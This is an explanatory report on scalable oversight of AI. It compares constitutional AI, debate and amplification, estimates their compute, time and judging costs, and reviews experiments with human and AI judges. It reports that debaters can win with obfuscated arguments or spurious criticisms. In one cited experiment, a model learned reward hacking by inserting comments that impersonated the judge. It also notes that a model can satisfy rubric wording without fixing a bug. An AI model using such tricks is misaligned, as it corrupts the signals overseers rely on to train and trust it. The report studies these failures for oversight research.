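Most rows don't include the person the original protocols were meant to help. Labs have mostly used AI to replace individual human verdicts, while people write the principles and rubrics and check how the trained model behaves. CriticGPT, a bug-finding model that OpenAI built in 2024 to help human raters, was closer to the original idea.

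Opponents are missing too. Apart from DeepMind's plan, no row has a second model whose reward depends on showing that the first is wrong.

### "No documented case" and "some version of scalable oversight"

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that there was "no documented case" of scalable oversight protocols in production at frontier labs. In August, Irving had seemed to give the opposite account, telling 80,000 Hours that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all combine character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring.

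Irving believes that since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, labs have used self-critique to train models, as well as tasks with checkable answers. The lab shows a model the result of a task and asks the model to judge it. He said this also works on tasks whose results are harder to check, but eventually stops working. He couldn't be certain, because he hadn't worked at a lab in that period. He had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and has since cofounded Resolution, an organisation that researches the alignment of superintelligence.

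Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of scalable oversight. Irving describes it as models supervising themselves as they get stronger, and he counts constitutional AI as an example. Most of the methods in the table fit that definition. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions, including one from 2016 that describes scalable oversight as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to train AI. Constitutional AI is an attempt to solve that problem, and Anthropic has documented its use for years, so Bodkin and colleagues' sentence would be false on the broadest reading. It is plausible if "such protocols" means full protocols like debate. As evidence of progress in limited scenarios, they cite Kenton and colleagues (2024), who tested debate between language models with weaker judges.

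The sentence is also weaker evidence than its wording suggests. It is a single line in the related-work section of a paper proposing that independent auditors question lab staff on whether they understand the AI-written research they approve. Bodkin and colleagues don't describe a search of system cards or technical reports. Still, the inventory above supports their claim about full protocols, and so does recent research on debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes current training pipelines as often using human feedback and AI feedback, and presents debate as a different way to label rewards.

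Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that production alignment training "relies a lot on human iteration and review". Anthropic had been using constitutional AI for more than two years by then, yet he treated scalable oversight as work that had yet to get going. He evidently meant something more demanding than constitutional AI, and he asked for methods that can keep scaling where no one can supply the right answer.

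Besides the difference between components and full protocols, there is a difference between plans and practice. Irving was talking partly about plans, and a lab can plan to use debate for years without training on it. His claim about self-critique since o1 is about practice, and the evidence for it differs by lab. Moonshot says explicitly that it did this with Kimi K2. OpenAI says that a judge model scored the o-series on safety, which confirms part of his guess. The evidence that OpenAI used model judges on hard-to-verify work in general comes from the press reports and the tools it sold to developers.

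Evidence that a lab uses AI reviewers in its daily work can also be mistaken for evidence that it uses them in training. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, read the output of another. This is oversight of a model in use, and it would become a training method only if the reviewing copy's assessments fed into the other copy's reward.

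### How constitutional AI differs from debate

Of all the methods in production, constitutional AI has the most obvious likeness to debate. It has a critic, a comparison of two answers and a judge. The original version of 2022 worked as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful response.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, and then rewrites it. It may repeat this several times with different principles.
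3. Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers to new prompts. A feedback model reads each pair with a principle and says which answer follows it better.
5. A preference model learns from these comparisons, along with human ratings of helpfulness, and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

If Anthropic used the same procedure on the login change from the first section, with a principle that code should be secure, the model would write the change, review it for security problems and revise it. Later, a feedback model would compare two versions of the change and pick the one that looks more secure. Both stages might well catch careless mistakes, but they would catch the open sessions only if the model happened to check the mobile app.

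**There is no opponent.** The model that writes the critique in step 2 is not rewarded for finding a real flaw or penalized for missing one. The two answers in step 4 are judged against each other, but neither can include criticism of the other. Bob, by contrast, has a reason to search until he finds the four lines that matter.

The notation that Lechner and colleagues use for debate makes the difference easy to see. Given a question x and a proposed answer y, the debaters take turns to produce arguments c₁, c₂, …, c₂ₙ, and the judge v decides on the basis of all of them:

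v(x, y, c₁, c₂, …, c₂ₙ).

In constitutional AI the feedback model F sees the question, two answers and a principle p:

F(x, y₁, y₂, p).

The feedback model is given no arguments from either side. It may reason in writing before it chooses, which Bai and colleagues found helpful, but then the only arguments it has are its own.

A debater's opponent also learns, so the debater has to keep improving. Irving compares training without such an opponent to training a Go program to beat an opponent of fixed strength. The program learns moves that work only against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong player. Similarly, a model trained long enough against a fixed preference model will find answers that score well without being good. A lab can limit this by stopping early or retraining the preference model, and Moonshot's continual updates to K2's critic have some of the same effect. But Moonshot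 updates the critic to agree with checkable results, whereas a debater trains to defeat the current version of its opponent.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. With ordinary AI feedback, accuracy collapsed as training went on because the model learned to exploit the judge. With debate, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there for many training steps. This stability would be valuable in practice because a lab without known answers can't tell when the exploitation starts or which earlier version of the model to go back to. However, the baseline was not Anthropic's full training recipe, and the tasks had known answers. Debate also levelled off below the accuracy that training directly on correct answers could reach.

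**Constitutional AI does not recursively narrow the question**, as Alice and Bob do when they reduce their disagreement from 15,000 lines to four. It repeats its critique and revision, but each pass covers the whole answer, and the feedback model then has to compare two whole answers. If the full change is too much for that model to assess, the procedure does not give it a smaller question.

Adding recursion to a current system might not help much. According to Irving, models that reason back and forth against each other lose accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. The theory also has gaps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a new debate protocol and explains that earlier work had found provably correct rules only for limited classes of problems. It remained unclear whether debate could break up highly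 complex problems in general. A lab that leaves out recursion today may therefore lose little in the short run, but it would lose more later, on work too large for any judge to take in at once.

**There is no argument that honesty is the winning strategy in constitutional AI.** For debate, theorists have proved versions of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, under fixed rules for what the debaters may do and how the judge must weigh their arguments. In constitutional AI, the best strategy is to write whatever the feedback model prefers, so a principle about honesty rewards answers that look honest to that model. If a model writes a change to login code and the model judging it has the same blind spot about mobile sessions, training will reward the resulting bug.

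Anthropic never claimed otherwise. Bai and colleagues gave good experimental evidence that the method made models less harmful while keeping them helpful. Irving says labs lack theory because decades of machine learning have taught them to trust experiments. He expects that trust to serve them well only while the experiments resemble the systems they are worried about.

An experiment exposed a serious weakness in the argument for debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates in which people argued about physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problems. The dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one would ask where. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that constitutional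 AI and amplification could run into the same problem once models do work that people can't reliably supervise.

A lab that replaced constitutional AI with debate would get a reward that an opponent keeps testing, and an argument for its soundness whose assumptions researchers can examine and try to repair, but no guarantee. This may add little for chat replies, where people can read the results and correct the principles. It would probably add more for code, research and long plans, the areas where labs have published least about how they use constitutional AI.

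### What labs don't publish

The inventory shows only what labs have chosen to disclose. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI spends a few paragraphs on general training, listing broad types of data, including material from human trainers, and explaining that the models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Those paragraphs don't describe the graders for that reasoning, so a reader can't tell from them whether the reward came from test suites, people, a single model or two models in debate.

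Labs like to publicise safety methods and have commercial reasons to hide methods that make a model more capable, so the gaps in what they disclose are not random. A lab that had trained its main model with debate for safety would probably have said so, because the announcement would impress regulators and researchers. The lack of an announcement is therefore some evidence that this hasn't happened. That evidence is much weaker if debate turned out to be a good way to train a better reasoner, because a lab might then treat it as a trade secret.

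The table may also be out of date, because most of its detailed descriptions come from 2025 or earlier and the leading models of October 2026 are newer. Methods change quickly even within one company, as they did across DeepSeek's three reports in a year. The 2026 debate results come from research experiments, and the main one tested debate on tasks with known answers. A lab could have started using debate in a production run since then without announcing it.

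Outside auditors could find out which oversight methods a lab uses in training. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 scheme by Brundage and colleagues that ranks AI audits by how much access the auditors get. At the second of its four levels and above, auditors would spend months inside a company, with access to its systems and the right to interview staff. They could ask which graders produced the reward in the main training run, and whether any model was rewarded for proving another model wrong.

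## How much compute and time does debate or amplification add?

Debate and amplification add the most compute and time during training, when each rollout (one complete attempt at a task) is scored. A simple grader reads the rollout once and returns a number. In a debate, the debaters read the rollout, argue about it and perhaps investigate it, and a judge follows the argument. The added compute and time depend on how much text the debaters and judge read and write, how long hardware sits idle between turns, and how many verdicts the model needs to learn the intended behavior.

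### Counting the tokens

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a debate with D debaters, R rounds and t tokens per turn, in which the judge writes v tokens to reach a verdict. As a fraction of a rollout of L tokens, the text written for the debate is

(D × R × t + v) / L.

As an illustration, suppose two debaters speak for three rounds at 1,000 tokens a turn and the judge writes 2,000 tokens, for a total of 8,000. A debate about a 500-token chat answer would then be 16 times as long as the answer. A debate about a 30,000-token agent run, such as an attempt at the login change including file searches and test runs, would add only about 27%. The sceptics' point about cost is therefore much stronger for chat than for long pieces of work, where human judges need the most help.

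The formula leaves out the cost of reading. Reading a token takes a model about as much arithmetic as writing one, but reading is cheaper because the hardware can read thousands of tokens at once and has to write them one by one. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, and both debaters and the judge read the whole agent run, their reading costs as much as writing 18,000 tokens, which raises the overhead from 27% to 87%.

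The formula also leaves out the tokens the lab would have used for grading anyway. A single model grader must also read the run and write a verdict, which uses 8,000 tokens on the same assumptions. The run and the debate together use 56,000 tokens, against 38,000 for the run and the single grader, so debate increases the tokens used per scored run by 47%. For the chat answer, the total with debate is 3.4 times the total with a single grader. If the lab would otherwise use a test suite that needs almost no compute, debate adds the full 87% to the run and raises the total for the chat answer to nearly 18 times what it would have been.

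Irving and colleagues designed debate to spare the judge most of this reading. Alice wrote the run, so she can continue without rereading it, and the judge needs to see only the disputed lines. If only Bob reads everything, the total falls to 44,000 tokens, 16% more than with a single grader.

| Cost of one scored rollout (illustrative, counted in written tokens) | 500-token answer | 30,000-token agent run |
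|---|---|---|
| Scored by a free test suite | 500 | 30,000 |
| Scored by a single model grader | 2,600 | 38,000 |
| Scored by debate, only Bob reads everything | 8,600 | 44,000 |
| Scored by debate, all three read everything | 8,800 | 56,000 |

Who reads the rollout matters more as rollouts get longer. For a 300,000-token run, a debate in which only Bob reads everything uses less than 2% more compute than a single grader, because each method involves one full reading. That would meet Christiano's demand that the overhead of alignment shrink as a share of the total. If Alice and the judge also read everything, the increase never drops below a third.

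Debate could add much more compute if Bob has to investigate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a code change. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value, the coder traces it step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the production system runs. If Bob writes 15,000 tokens of searches and test runs to find such a point in the 30,000-token login change, the total rises from 44,000 to 59,000 tokens, which is 55% more than with a single grader. A bigger change takes longer to search, so the number of tokens Bob needs probably grows with the rollout, and he will miss things if a lab caps it. Running several debates on each rollout multiplies the added compute again.

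### One path or the whole tree

If amplification splits every question into three subquestions and goes four levels below the first, the number of model calls is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.

With five subquestions per question, amplification over a five-level tree would take 781 model calls. A debate over the same tree takes five calls, one per level, because the debaters argue about only one of the subquestions each time they move down a level.

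A lab that trains with amplification doesn't have to expand the whole tree of subquestions for every example. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed, a person puts three subquestions to the current model, which answers each in a single step, so one example takes about four calls. Earlier rounds of training have already taught the model to do the work of the lower levels. But if the current model answers a subquestion wrongly, the mistake goes into the answer that the next model learns.

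Debate saves compute by following a single path, but only if someone can pick the right one. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can find the flaw, so Bob has to guess among the 81 questions at the bottom, and he guesses correctly in one debate out of 81 on average. At five calls per debate, that is 405 calls, more than three times as many as the whole tree takes. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that with q subclaims per claim and d levels, this kind of debate takes about qᵈ attempts to catch one flaw. Until Bob catches one, Alice has no incentive in training to stop making such arguments.

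### Theoretical limits on the work

The original theory of debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it gives little indication of how much compute debate would need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped that assumption. In its protocol, the model that argues for the correct answer needs little more computation than it would to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgements stays fixed, however much computation the problem takes. For example, a human rater judging a debate about a legal contract would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. The proofs also cover judges whose answers vary at random.

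Debate shifts work from the judge to the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that one debater, Alice, must write a complete argument that a person could check step by step, so that the other, Bob, can point to one wrong step. For a code change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This could take far longer than writing the code.

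*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge needs to make only a few queries to the debate transcript. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols that use a single model instead of two debaters, which would save the compute needed to train an opponent.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first proposed in 2025, tries to keep the short path and still deal with obfuscated arguments. It works as follows:

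1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. He doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for d levels, until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, provided she named its direction correctly. Suppose one of her three subclaims is false and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a one-in-three chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his error there is a third. If she hides the flaw in the same way at each level, his error shrinks to a ninth at the second level and 1/81 at the fourth, so she earns almost nothing by hiding it.

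The 2026 version of the paper proves two things about this game. If Alice is dishonest, there is a strategy for Bob that beats her on average and takes not too much more computation than hers. If Alice is honest, she can always win in expectation, but only on two conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim she raises, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. (The first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three authors who joined later corrected it.)

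A conclusion that rests on a lot of overlapping evidence is stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. A chain of reasoning that fails when any one of its q steps fails has ρ = q. The login change is closer to a chain, since it is safe only if every route that opens a session also closes it. Alice could therefore lose a debate even when she is honestly defending correct code. As a remedy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having her supply enough reliable tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

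For stable arguments, a lab needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, instead of qᵈ. With four levels (d), ten subclaims (q) and ρ = 2, that is roughly 16 debates instead of 10,000. But the paper's upper limit on the compute for a single debate contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and over ten billion for ten. The saving is therefore large only when there are many subclaims, which is also when the proven limit is very high. The limit probably overstates the compute needed, because it assumes Bob works through every possible combination of answers, whereas a trained model would just output probabilities.

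A more serious gap is that the proof shows a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no way to find it. The construction uses the true answers at every step, which nobody has, so a lab would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with two copies of a one-billion-parameter model, running three full debates on each reading-comprehension question for up to 100 rounds of training. The models learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training learns, and they deny that the models' size alone explains it. But they tested only one very small model, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

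### Waiting for the next turn

Debate can also slow training down even when it uses few tokens, because Bob can't reply until Alice has spoken. If a model writes 50 tokens a second (again an illustration), six turns of 1,000 tokens take two minutes and the verdict takes another 40 seconds. The 500-token chat answer took ten seconds to write, so the lab waits 170 seconds for a scored answer, compared with 50 seconds with a single grader. The 30,000-token agent run took ten minutes, not counting the time to run its tests, so debate raises the wait there by about a fifth.

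Amplification's 121 calls use far more tokens, but copies of the model can answer all 81 questions at the bottom of the tree at the same time. The whole tree takes about nine steps in sequence: four to ask the questions, one to answer them and four to combine the answers.

Idle hardware costs a lab almost as much as busy hardware. Engineers can fill the gaps by starting new rollouts while earlier debates finish, but those rollouts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which makes training less reliable if the delay grows. They can also cut the wait by having the debaters speak at the same time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had both debaters open without seeing each other's case and then both reply, so four speeches took two steps. Using a human judge instead of a model would add hours to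 any of these schedules.

### Wrong verdicts and wasted rollouts

A judge who makes mistakes raises the cost of every method, because the model needs more examples to learn the same thing. Suppose a correct answer should earn +1 and a wrong one −1, and the judge gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e. A correct answer then earns on average

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e,

and a wrong one earns the negative of this. The gap between them has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2e, while single verdicts are about as noisy as before. Averaging over n verdicts reduces noise in proportion to 1/√n, so the lab needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many samples to see the smaller gap equally clearly. This comes to 1.6 times as many at 10% error, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

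A better judge can therefore reduce the total compute a lab needs, even if each sample takes more. If debate cut random error from 30% to 20%, the lab would need fewer than half as many samples. That would more than offset the 47% increase in compute for each agent run, but not the increase for each chat answer, which takes 3.4 times as much compute to score.

But a lab can reduce random error with fewer tokens by asking the same judge for several verdicts and taking the majority. If seven verdicts are independent and each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 13% of the time. The judge has already read the run, so six more verdicts of 2,000 tokens each bring the total to 50,000 tokens, compared with 56,000 for a debate in which everyone reads everything. To justify the extra tokens, debate has to correct mistakes that the judge repeats every time, since a majority vote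 can't fix those.

Taking more samples doesn't correct those mistakes. If a judge overlooks the mobile app, all seven verdicts on the login change will be wrong in the same way, and further training will make the model more confident that leaving sessions open is fine. Models also learn to exploit such blind spots during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the model trained without an opponent learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Tricks like this also carried over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question.

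Lechner and colleagues give a theoretical reason to worry more about wrong verdicts in debate than in ordinary learning. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, the best methods end up with about the same error rate as the labels. In their model of debate, the learner sees only verdicts on arguments, and its error rate may stay well above the judge's. They also construct problems that two opposing debaters can never learn, but that cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes. These are worst cases that need not resemble code review, but they show that using little compute per verdict does not guarantee efficient learning from debate.

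*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that a varied panel of judges might reduce this risk. A panel of five requires roughly five times as much judging as a single judge. It helps only to the extent that the judges make different errors, and models from one lab may not.

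### What training experiments have cost

Early experiments were small. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described an attempt to train debaters that did not make judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to debate questions about short stories, and this raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Much of the compute went to reading the stories, since a debate with four speeches could require the model to read a story four times. The stories ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so the team started from a version of the model with a much longer context window. They also had to fine-tune the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, because the original agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time.

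The judge got most of debate's gain in accuracy over a lone debater from reading two cases that the models had written independently for opposite answers. Models can write such cases in parallel. However, as the models became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy improved with debate but not with independently written cases.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports the largest published test. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote one critique, and the judge gave eight verdicts, which were averaged to set the reward. The baseline without Bob also used eight verdicts. Early in the baseline's training, each verdict ran to about 3,000 words, so the judge wrote about 24,000 words to score one solution. Bob's critique had a limit of 50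 to 150 words. He also reasoned privately before writing it, but the visible debate added very little to grading that already used a lot of compute.

The method added compute and time mainly by slowing learning. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players, Alice and Bob, stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. By a crude calculation, those two changes could mean up to eight times as many steps, although learning rarely slows in exact proportion. Bob's half of the batch took less compute than it might seem, because the system sampled several critiques of each solution instead of writing a new solution for each critique. The paper also lists two other drawbacks: the software is more complex, and Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning because they share one set of weights. Separate weights would double the memory needed.

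The best accuracy rose from 72.6% with the simple grader to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. A two-point gain is small for so many more steps, but training longer with the simple grader would not have achieved it, because accuracy with that grader fell after its peak.

Debate worked worse without the word limit, because the judge favoured length. Bob wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate. An extra round helped only when the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and holding its response to under fifty words. With a rebuttal from Alice, this weaker judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with one critique. If that holds elsewhere, a lab could offset part of the compute debate adds by using less for the judge. The saving may be smaller than it looks, because less reliable verdicts also slowed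 training.

Other results from 2026 differ on how much of this procedure a lab needs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a study that trained no debaters, found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic tasks, and that one independent critique gave most of the benefit. In the earlier illustration, one critique and a verdict would take 3,000 written tokens instead of 8,000. The critique helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

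DeepMind's preliminary tests suggest that the critic needs to be trained alongside Alice. A critic that wasn't gave results similar to having no critic, or worse. But Gould and colleagues, in a study that DeepMind's paper cites, found that optimising the critic added little. They picked the best of several attempts as a substitute for training, which gives Alice less opportunity to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. A lab would want to find out first whether the critic needs training, because using a fixed critic would remove most of the slowdown.

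Training Bob may not even make him honest. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind paper discusses, Alice's accuracy rose while Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms. DeepMind's researchers note that the starting model could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. They still expect models trained by debate to learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. Token counts don't include the time engineers spend finding the right restrictions.

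### Debate against majority voting

Researchers also use debate to get better answers from models that are already trained. Several copies answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The obvious alternative is to draw the same number of independent answers and take the most common one. Three copies debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine independent answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Huang and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison on reasoning problems and found debate no better than voting.

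Such debates waste some compute because the copies often go on after they have nothing to add. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a small model to decide when to stop a debate. At inference, it used about as many tokens as other methods and often fewer, although the paper doesn't claim that it always uses fewer than simple prompting. Generating the moderator's training data took about 11.25 million tokens, 87% of them input, which again shows how much of debate's token use is reading.

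These comparisons count against debate as a way of making a model smarter, but they measure answer quality at inference, not how well debate works for oversight. In the voting experiments, all the copies are trying to get the right answer. An overseer has to score a model that may have learned to mislead, and if every copy has learned the same trick, the misleading answer will win the vote. Voting also needs answers that a program can match and count. It works for the final number in a calculation, but two attempts at the login change will never agree on all 15,000 lines.

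### The bill for current reinforcement learning

All of these overheads apply to the reinforcement-learning stage of training, so their effect on a lab's total training compute depends on how large that stage is. It was probably a small part of the total when OpenAI released o1 in 2024. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as pretraining. Other labs rarely publish the split.

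If reinforcement learning is 2% of a lab's training compute, a 47% increase in that compute adds less than 1% to the total. If reinforcement learning is half of the total, the same increase adds 23.5%, and the version of debate in which only Bob reads everything adds 8%. As an illustration, on a $1 billion training budget, the 23.5% and 8% increases would be about $235 million and $80 million, assuming the same number of training steps. If reinforcement learning needed twice as many steps, that would add another $500 million or more.

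As models take on longer tasks, a debate of fixed length needs less compute relative to the rollout it scores, but each percentage point of overhead costs more money as labs put more of their computing into reinforcement learning. How much of its lead a lab would lose by using debate depends on which trend is stronger, and on whether engineers can train two players without slowing the first one down.

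A lab could use less compute by running debates on one rollout in ten and scoring the rest with a reward model trained on the verdicts. An overhead of 47% would fall to about 5%, plus the compute for the reward model. But on the other nine rollouts, the reward model would grade Alice without an opponent to point out its mistakes, so the lab would have to keep retraining it on fresh debates.

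## Does AI feedback remove the cost of human judges?

AI feedback removes most of the hours that people would spend judging debates, but a lab still has to find out whether the AI's verdicts are right. Suppose a lab trains a model on one million debates, and a person would take 15 minutes to judge each one. Human judging would take 250,000 hours and cost $12.5 million at $50 an hour, which is 1.25% of the budget for a $1 billion training run.

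The cost of human judging depends heavily on who the judges are. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid people $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes of work judging a debate about a detective story, plus $0.50 if their verdict was right. At those rates, a million verdicts would cost at most $5 million. A million verdicts from the senior engineers in the login example, who take 40 minutes per verdict and cost $150 an hour, would cost $100 million. That is a lot for one part of training, but a lab spending $1 billion on a training run could afford it.

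### Finding experts and waiting for them

The lab may have more trouble finding judges than paying them. A million verdicts at forty minutes each would occupy about 340 senior engineers for a year. Expertise is also narrow. Samuel Bowman, whose group at New York University (NYU) has tested debate with human judges, described a set of hard science questions in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Specialists in the right subfield could answer them, but scientists from other fields did poorly, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. A lab that trains a model on chemistry, law and login systems therefore needs three separate pools of judges.

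Even for questions that need no specialist, many volunteers are not chosen as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) surveyed 650 people about COVID-19, shortlisted 158 and used 51 as judges. Some of this selection was to balance backgrounds, so it doesn't mean only 8% of people can judge a debate. But the final choice also favoured people who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, qualities a lab would also want.

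Waiting for verdicts could be worse than either problem. Suppose the million debates are split into 1,000 training steps of 1,000 debates each, and 100 judges are on duty day and night. Judging then takes two and a half hours per step, or 104 days for the whole run. With 1,000 judges on duty, it would take about ten days, but filling every shift would require more than 4,000 people.

Labs usually avoid this wait by collecting human labels before the training run. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* refers to this practice when it calls human labels expensive and "often offline". But the model keeps changing during training, so a reward model trained on those labels has to score answers that look less and less like the ones people rated. In debate, both debaters change, so old verdicts probably go out of date faster.

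### The price of an AI verdict

Constitutional AI was the first well-known method to replace human ratings with a model's ratings on a large scale, but Bai and colleagues didn't directly test which kind of label worked better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran that test at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations, using human labels in one version and AI labels in the other. The AI labeller chose the better answer in each pair, and it was shown the pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

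Human evaluators then preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline trained only on examples 71% of the time for summaries, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. Evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels.

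Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, leaving out some costs on both sides. The gap has since widened a lot. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), as of 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than $0.01.

Longer work costs more to judge, but an AI judge is still far cheaper than a human one. For example, if a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, reading the 30,000-token attempt at the login change and writing a 2,000-token verdict would cost 8 cents. Forty minutes of the engineer's time costs $100. A million verdicts would cost $80,000 instead of $100 million, and the lab could have them within hours if it ran enough copies of the judge.

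These comparisons don't show how often the cheaper AI labels are right. Lee and colleagues measured success by what human evaluators preferred, on tasks those evaluators could judge. Their result shows that AI labels can replace ordinary human labels on such tasks, but not that AI labels are right where people's own labels would be wrong.

On harder tasks, early AI labels could be very poor. In *HRLAIF* (2024), ranking nine answers to one prompt cost about ¥150 with human annotators and ¥0.32 with a model. On maths problems, the model picked the better answer only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more careful, multi-stage procedure raised this to 80% and cost ¥0.35. If the remaining errors are random, a lab needs nearly three times as many samples to learn the same thing as it would with error-free labels. It can easily afford the extra labels, but it also has to generate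 the extra rollouts.

However, AI errors are often systematic. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI labels tend to be low-noise and high-bias, and collecting more of them does not correct the bias. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats AI preferences as a stand-in for human ones and examines how their bias affects what the trained model learns. It cites recent work that corrects this bias by combining many AI labels with a small number of good human ones, so some good human labels are still needed.

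### What a rubric can carry

Several labs now give their model graders written rubrics, as the training reports for Gemini 2.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 describe. A rubric lets a lab reuse an expert's knowledge. In the login example, an engineer who knows about the mobile app could add the question "Does every route that opens a session close it after a password reset?" It might take her three hours to write a full set of such questions, and the grader could then apply them to every attempt at the task.

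Liu and colleagues used a small version of this method to prepare their experiment. They adapted a rubric from competitive debating and had a language model score each AI-written debate against it. If either side fell below the standard, the system rewrote the debate using the model's comments. Rubric grading suits this task because people had already worked out what a good debate speech looks like.

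A rubric covers only the faults that its writer thought of. If the engineer forgets the mobile app, her rubric will omit it, and the grader will miss the bug every time. The model in training may also learn to satisfy the wording of an item without doing what the engineer intended, for example by adding a comment that says all sessions are closed. Experts then have to read some of the high-scoring answers, find the trick and rewrite the item. Rubrics therefore reduce the amount of human judging, but the work that remains takes more skill.

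### How well people judge debates

Replacing human judges would be a greater loss if their verdicts were very reliable. The most careful study of their reliability is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which the NYU debate team argued about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short verified quotes. In a second arrangement, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

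Nineteen people took part between February and August 2023, including twelve undergraduates from the debate team. They completed 413 sessions, 163 of them with GPT-4 arguing. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after human consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued, judges did about equally well in both formats (78% in debate and 80% in consultancy), perhaps because GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at defending wrong answers.

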